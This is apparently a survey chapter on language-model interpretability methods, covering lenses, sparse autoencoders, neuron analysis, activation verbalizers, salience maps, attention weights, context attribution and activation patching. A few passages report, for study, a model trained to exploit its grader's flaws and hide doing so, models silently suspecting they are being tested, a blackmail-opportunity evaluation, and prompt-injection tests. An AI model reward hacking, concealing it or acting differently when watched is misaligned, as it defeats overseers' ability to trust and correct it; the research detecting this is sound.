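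The tuned lens is a probe for the model's own final answer, and like other probes, it can produce an answer the model has not yet computed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way. If a prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands, a middle layer may so far contain only "Italy". Training rewards the tuned lens for turning that into "Rome", which hides the intermediate step the researcher wanted to see.

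The same study proposes the Jacobian lens, which takes its matrix from the model's derivatives instead:

$$M_\ell^\top=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

averaged over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The ranking shows which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. In one test, the instructions told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top words went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers, and only in the last few layers switched to the rest of "crookedly".

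The Jacobian lens is still noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and it can only identify concepts that are single tokens. The words clearly active at one time, at most about 25, never account for more than 10% of the variance of the activations. This small part still matters for what the model can report. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part made of lens directions, with 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then tried to change which item the model would name when it had to think of, say, a sport. Swapping the lens part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

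Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for an improved version. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each cluster, and learns how to weight them, which mostly means discarding clusters that give poor rankings. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it also filters out words judged to be spurious, so researchers have to trust that the filter doesn't remove anything real.

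### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't depend on the vocabulary, because it learns its own set of directions. It is a small network that takes an activation $h$, turns it into a long list of mostly zero numbers $f$, and rebuilds the activation from the list:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

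$$\mathcal L=\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The list of $f_i$ is usually many times longer than the activation, which fits the superposition hypothesis. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature, and $f_i$ measures how active it is.

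The features come without names, so a person or a language model has to describe what the texts that most activate each feature have in common. For SAEs with millions of features, only a language model can do this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* automates the process and offers five ways to score the descriptions, for example by checking whether another model can use a description to pick out the texts that activate the feature.

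Anthropic's 2023 *decomposing language models into understandable components* split 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Artificially activating a feature changed the model's output in predictable ways, and similar features appeared in different models.

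But the loss only rewards accurate and sparse reconstructions, not features that the model itself uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds and found that only about 30% of the features matched. Bushnaq (2024) reports in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Bushnaq suspects that many people missed this because papers reported the loss on a linear scale, which hides the fact that lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more compute than lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5.

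Two studies in 2025 tested whether SAEs were at least useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, while no single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Combining about 20 features worked on familiar data but clearly less well on new kinds of attack. Even a linear probe trained on the full SAE reconstructions did worse on the new attacks than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets under difficult conditions, such as very few examples or wrong labels. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

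These tests mostly concern concepts the researcher can already label, which gives probes an obvious advantage. SAEs could still help find concepts nobody was looking for. Even so, the DeepMind team reduced its work on SAEs, and Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by late 2026 Anthropic's team had also moved away from trying to decompose models fully.

### Are single neurons good enough?

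Researchers trained SAEs because single neurons had seemed uninterpretable. Cammarata recalls that in one 2023 result, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in another, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable. Several groups now argue that the neurons of current models are much more interpretable.

In many current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can either add its vector $w$ to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam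 engines.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the claim on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because a description as broad as "something about US states" would pass for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone.

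An older objection to interpreting individual neurons is that many of them fire on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, answer it by looking at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, which a description based only on the inputs missed. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Looking at outputs makes the neuron's effect easier to interpret, but "John" is a word rather than a concept, and making it more likely does not show which John the model is representing.

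SAEs also seem to have less of an advantage over neurons than they once did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and used them to trace circuits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without training or labels and tested them on practical tasks. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

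The critics' best evidence concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token if loss could rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched an MLP that processes every token. With its neurons included, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, or 12% if one ranks them all together. Bushnaq's warning about loss also applies here, because a rise of a few percent may correspond to a lot of training compute.

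This means that a full account of one prediction by a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each neuron's role is clear. It doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test next. The choice of texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the descriptions came from and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, because interpretability matters most where a model behaves unexpectedly.

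There is also a theoretical disagreement about superposition in neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) takes the standard view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. Linsefors argues that superposition in both the neurons and the residual stream would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. Even if Linsefors is right, the connections between neurons would still be hard to read, because they all run through the crowded residual stream. The weights can therefore strongly link two units that are never active together, as Turner and colleagues point out for features in general.

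### Describing activations in sentences

Lenses give single words, and SAE features and neurons need someone to describe them. Some newer tools train a language model to describe activations directly. *LatentQA* trains one to answer open-ended questions about an activation, using examples with known answers. For example, if the activation comes from a conversation in which the model was instructed to talk about quantum mechanics, the correct answer mentions quantum mechanics.

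A question can give the answering model too much help. If a researcher asks whether an activation represents the user as Russian, the answering model can guess from the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simply rewording the question could shift the scores of such tools by 10%. Their own method asks no question and needs no correct answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

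$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|h-\text{reconstructor}(z)\|_2^2 .$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases as the reconstruction improves. Both first train on summaries of the text before the activation, because without this step some runs degenerated into garbled text that still improved the reconstruction. The descriptions account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage and 60–80% after the full training.

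The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them in several ways. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French to find out whether the two copies had developed a private code. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also tested whether the descriptions contain facts that a reader could infer from the text, such as a user's occupation. Accuracy improved during training, though on one test only from 83% to 86%. As the researchers acknowledge, a language model that simply read the text would also do well on these tests.

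The descriptions contain many false details, and training does not reduce them. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. General themes are right more often than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they need other evidence for claims about the model's reasoning.

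Some of that evidence comes from interventions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the original activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

They also had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it and to hide that it did so. Agents with the descriptions could find the cause without access to the training data, and agents with an SAE did no better than agents without one. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so its mentions of the flaws might have come from its own weights instead of from the activation. Verbalizers for a later layer did not mention the general idea of such flaws, which makes this less likely.

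The most consequential use is to detect when a model suspects a test but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of responses from real coding sessions, and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced a suspicion. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. These results support using the method to compare sets of responses, but the rates themselves depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. On a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model's written reasoning did.

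## How salience maps score input tokens

A salience map gives each token in the prompt a score for how much a particular output depended on it, whereas probes, lenses and learned features describe activations. Researchers usually display the scores as colours behind the words. Ideally, the map for the Colosseum prompt would show a strong colour on "Colosseum" and hardly any on "the".

A researcher must first choose the output score $f$. If $f$ is the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", a word like "city" gets little credit for favouring city names in general. Using a probability as $f$ causes problems for gradient-based methods. The derivative of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, so if the model assigns "Rome" a probability of 99%, all the gradients are close to zero, however much the answer depends on the prompt.

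The researcher also has to choose a baseline, which is the alternative input to compare the original with. Deleting "Colosseum", replacing it with "Louvre" and setting its embedding to zero create different baselines, which can give different scores.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest map uses the gradient of $f$ with respect to each token's embedding $x_i$, which takes one backward pass through the model. This gives a rate of change for each number in the embedding. Researchers often reduce these to a single score per token by taking the length of the gradient vector, which discards the sign. Gradient times input keeps the sign by taking the dot product with the embedding:

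$$s_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the gradient stayed the same all the way.

Often it doesn't. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input,

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x),$$

with input 2 and baseline 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 0 as well, even though the output would have been 0 without this input.

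Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the score is $(2-0)\times 1/2=1$.

Integrated gradients always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. With only one input, completeness alone determines the score, so it is easy to see how the baseline changes it:

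| Baseline | Output at baseline | Integrated gradients for input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four scores are correct, because each gives the change in output from a different starting point. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. No actual text has these embeddings, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small ones, so zero is a reasonable way to represent the absence of input. Researchers approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, and can check the result by adding up the scores.

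In one application, researchers used salience maps to examine a classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The maps showed that it sensibly relied on "how many" to predict a number, but also that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which the researchers would hardly have guessed from its accuracy.

The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Others later found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives new sets of conditions under which the method is unique.

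### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and continues down to the tokens. Suppose a unit computes $z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j$ and has received relevance $R_j$. A common rule passes this on in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j ,$$

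where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately passes its relevance on unchanged. The shares at every layer should add up to the output logit, apart from what the constants $b_j$ and $\varepsilon$ absorb.

Sometimes the constants receive all the relevance. In the one-input network above, the only unit that depends on $x$ is off when $x$ is 2, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and this rule gives $x$ a score of 0, as the gradient does. Ancona and colleagues showed in 2018 that in ReLU networks without such constants, the rule is equivalent to gradient times input.

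Transformers need additional LRP rules because an attention head multiplies its weights by vectors that also depend on the input, and researchers have to decide how to split the relevance between the two. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the MLP layers. AttnLRP (2024) has rules for attention and normalisation too. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of AttnLRP, gradient times input with modified derivatives at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers. It takes one backward pass, while integrated gradients takes dozens or hundreds. Researchers can also stop propagating relevance partway through the model, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did to score attention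 heads instead of tokens.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This is a defect for a researcher who wants to know which inputs the function depends on, but less clearly so for one who wants to know how a particular network computes its answer.

### Deleting and replacing tokens

Leave-one-out runs the model again without token $i$ and takes the difference, $s_i=f(x)-f(x_{-i})$. This intervenes on the input directly, so the score is the true effect of the deletion. But it understates the importance of redundant text. If a prompt states twice that the Colosseum is in Rome, deleting either sentence changes the output little, so both get a score near zero.

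Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging over all the contexts in which a token could appear:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens and $f(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. An equivalent procedure is to add the tokens one at a time in a random order, record how much each one changes the output, and average over all orders. If either of the two sentences about Rome is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, whichever comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each scores 1/2 on average.

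Shapley values are complete, like integrated gradients, but the two can divide the same total differently. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the full score of 1 because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley procedure changes one input at a time and averages over both orders. In either order, the output stays at 0 after the first change and rises to 1 after the second, so each input gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

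Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the tokens, about a million runs for a 20-word sentence, so SHAP, a popular family of methods, approximates them. Many of the subsets are also fragments unlike the text the model was trained on, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because important information is missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) contrasts this problem with the weakness of gradients, which describe changes too small to be of interest. The paper's remedy is to train the model on masked text from the start.

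For an existing model, researchers can replace a token with a plausible alternative instead of deleting it. The score then depends on which alternative they choose. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" should change the answer, but replacing it with "Trevi Fountain" should not. Averaging over many replacements gives a more stable score but requires more runs.

### Testing maps on random networks

A map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this problem in image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. If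 a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change in both tests.

Salience maps from plain gradients changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed nearly the same even when all the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

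For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on how the maps are compared. With several layers randomised, the bird in the picture was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. But when the comparison included the sign of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible whatever the gradient is. In a language model, tokens with large embeddings could get large scores for the same reason.

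Later papers often overstate these results. *PatchLens*, for example, says they show that saliency maps fail standard sanity checks, although some methods passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the image tests and found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to the random weights.

The results of these tests depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. A method that passes may still be wrong, since the test only shows that the map depends on the weights in some way.

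### The limits of complete methods

Completeness is one reason why integrated gradients and SHAP are popular. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness does not help with a common use of the scores, inferring how the output would respond if an input changed somewhat.

The problem arises even with one input. The function in the earlier example is flat at $x=2$, while $g(x)=x/2$ is rising there. A third function, $h$, climbs to 2 at $x=1$ and then falls to 1 at $x=2$. All three equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives each of them a score of 1. A user therefore can't tell from the score whether raising $x$ a little would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

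The theorem extends this to many inputs, and covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user cares about.
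- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour in that range, such as "rising" and "falling", from the score alone. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second hypothesis when it holds, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the first one holds. Then for any rule the user adopts,

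$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

and random guessing does equally well. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same score, by adjusting what they do further away.

This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, and training might produce only models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on real data, ten for each dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would increase the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as bad as guessing. The researchers did not test language models, whose input tokens are discrete, but they expect the proof to carry over to inputs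 with more than a few possible values.

Despite the theorem, completeness can still be used to determine how much the output differs in total between the baseline and the input. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on inputs changed to suit the question.

Agreement between several complete methods is only weak evidence that their scores are right, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the standard axioms tend to force similar scores. When inputs are correlated, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no full ranking of such inputs can be both faithful and stable across these models.

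### The dispute over attention weights

An attention head assigns a weight to every token it reads from, so attention weights seem to provide a salience map without extra computation. Researchers began a well-known dispute in 2019 over whether these weights explain anything.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. They argued that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They found that neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, compared with 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. In one negative review, the largest attention weight was on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that were highest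 on "was" and gave essentially the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network alone, so no trained network had produced them. Many combinations of weights can give the same prediction, because the prediction is a single number and a film review has 179 words on average. A second possible explanation also doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.960 with equal weights on every word and 0.964 with learned weights.

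They then trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's version. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, they used each set to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. But on one of the four datasets, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals.

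So the learned attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that this network's prediction depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, and concede that their results should worry anyone who wants to treat attention as the only faithful explanation.

The case against reading attention as a salience map is stronger for transformers because they have many heads, and after the first layers the vector at each position contains information from earlier positions. A head that attends to "city" may be picking up information about the Colosseum that another head has put there. A large weight also has little effect if the head's value matrix maps the vector close to zero. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) ran experiments with people, using only tasks where attention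 does correlate with other importance measures. It concluded that even there, attention did not work as an explanation that improves trust and reliance.

### Tracing answers to retrieved text

Chatbots often answer questions using documents that a search system adds to the prompt. Context attribution aims to find the passages that led to a statement in the answer, which may differ from the passages that support it. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can lead to a statement without supporting it.

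MIRAGE, a method by Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses gradients. It first computes the model's next-token probabilities at each point in the answer, with and without the documents. Where the two sets of probabilities differ unusually strongly, it treats the answer token $y$ as dependent on the documents. It then finds the token $y'$ that the model would have chosen without them, and scores each document token $j$ by

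$$s_j=\big\|\nabla_{x_j}\big(p(y)-p(y')\big)\big\|_2 .$$

In the paper's illustration, "few" in a document makes the model write "smaller" instead of "PC". The documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens become the citations.

On questions in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators in 86.7% of cases when its threshold was tuned on 142 annotated examples, and in 83.4% without tuning. An 11-billion-parameter model that checks whether a document implies the answer reached 84.2%, but only with machine translation. The annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so these figures do not measure whether the model that generated the answer used the document.

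Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete sentences instead. They remove random subsets of the context, record the probability $p$ that the model gives its original statement each time, and fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_iv_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_i$ are the scores. A penalty pushes most of them to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 98. Each weight reflects a sentence's average effect when random others are missing, so two sentences with the same information can share the credit, much as with Shapley values.

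On three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat gradients, attention, text similarity and leave-one-out. Average attention came close on Llama 3 8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. In tests with prompt injections, ContextCite gave the malicious text the highest score of any source more than 95% of the time. The main comparison favours ContextCite somewhat, because the comparison's metric is how well each method predicts the effect of removing sentences, and ContextCite learns from such removals.

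The number of runs remains a practical problem, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once. Long chains of reasoning are also difficult to score, because an answer may depend directly on a step the model wrote and only indirectly on the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the scores of successive steps to trace the answer back to the prompt. On two question sets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this did better than scoring the answer alone in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

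### How well the scores hold up

Most evaluations remove the highest-scoring text and check how much the output changes. This can fail when the model can answer without that text. For example, a model may have learned in training that the Colosseum is in Rome, so it gives the same answer without the passage it would otherwise have used. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that such prior knowledge limited the measured effect for every method it tested.

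The choice of measure also matters. One can remove the highest-scoring tokens, keep only those tokens, or check whether the scores add up to the change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these tests are not equivalent and that complete methods pass the last one automatically. Another common pair of measures keeps more or less of each token depending on its score. A method with higher average scores therefore keeps more of the text, which can be enough to make it look better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making every method keep the same expected amount.

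Researchers can apply the same methods to internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 SAE features and compared the scores with the effects of steering each feature. For a linear probe, SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and about zero with their direction. At least in this setting, then, the sign of a SHAP score is almost useless for predicting which way an intervention will push the output. The probe's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

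Gradient maps can still suggest what to test. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) investigated why models answer multiple-choice questions better when the context comes before the question and options. The context received 2.38 times as much gradient in that order. The researchers then blocked attention from the options to the context, and accuracy fell by 26.8% on average. When they kept the worse order but repeated the options after the context, accuracy rose by 8.2%. These interventions, rather than the gradients, show that the model relies on attention from the options to the context.

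*Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) also shows why the follow-up matters. It examined how the position of relevant examples in the prompt affects diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Gradients were largest for examples at the beginning and end of the prompt, but the models' accuracy declined steadily with position. Someone who saw only the salience map would have expected accuracy to recover at the far end.

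### What people see in the highlights

*PatchLens*, summarising earlier user studies, reports that people systematically assume that highlighted regions caused the model's output, even when the model doesn't rely on them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 people used salience maps for image classifiers to judge which of two concepts mattered more to the model. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong concept.

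When people read a salience map over text, the words themselves affect how important each one seems. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) coloured the words of short reviews at random and collected 7,500 ratings of how important each word seemed to be to the model. The ratings depended on colour, but also on irrelevant properties such as word length and capitalisation. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the same biases with Wikipedia sentences. The biases appeared with real SHAP scores as well as random ones, so better scores alone will not remove them.

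## How causal mediation analysis swaps activations between runs

A salience map can show that the answer "Rome" depends on the word "Colosseum", but not which activations carry that influence through the model. Causal mediation analysis tests this by changing the activations. The method comes from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine, and its main definitions go back to Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001).

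### Total, direct and indirect effects

One of Pearl's examples is a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

To separate the direct and indirect effects, we imagine patients in hypothetical situations. The direct effect is the change in health if a patient took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is the change in health if the patient did not take the drug but took as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

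Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a researcher can run the same language model on the same text under any intervention, whereas doctors can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

Let $a$ be the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", $a'$ the same prompt with "Louvre", and $Y$ the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". Write $Y(a',M(a))$ for the output when the model runs on $a'$, but component $M$ has the activation it would have had on $a$. Then

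$$\begin{aligned}\text{total effect}&=Y(a)-Y(a'),\\ \text{direct effect}&=Y(a,M(a'))-Y(a'),\\ \text{indirect effect}&=Y(a',M(a))-Y(a').\end{aligned}$$

"Direct" here covers every path that avoids $M$, including paths through other components. It doesn't mean a component's own contribution to the logits.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Activation patching measures an indirect effect with three runs of the model:

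1. In the clean run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the Louvre prompt.
3. In the patched run, it processes the Louvre prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the stored one from the clean run. All later layers then compute as usual.

This version is called denoising, and it tests whether the clean activation is enough to restore the answer. In noising, the researcher does the reverse and inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the model needs the clean one.

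To compare prompts, researchers often convert the result into a percentage. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, use

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{Y_{\text{patched}}-Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{clean}}-Y_{\text{corrupted}}}\times100 .$$

If the logit difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, recovery is 50%. Recovery can be negative or exceed 100%. Researchers usually repeat the patched run for each layer and position and plot the results as a grid. For a ten-token prompt, patching the residual stream of GPT-2 small takes 120 runs.

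### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used this approach to find which parts of GPT-2 are responsible for gender stereotypes. They measured bias as the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. For example, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, for a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14-1\approx 92.6$.

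"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping the word "nurse" in the prompt but giving the neuron the activation it had when "man" replaced "nurse". The paper used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small but 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the model learned the stereotypes in training.

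Replacing 4% of the neurons had as much effect as replacing all of them. More than half of that 4% were in the embedding or the first layer, which isn't very informative, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word.

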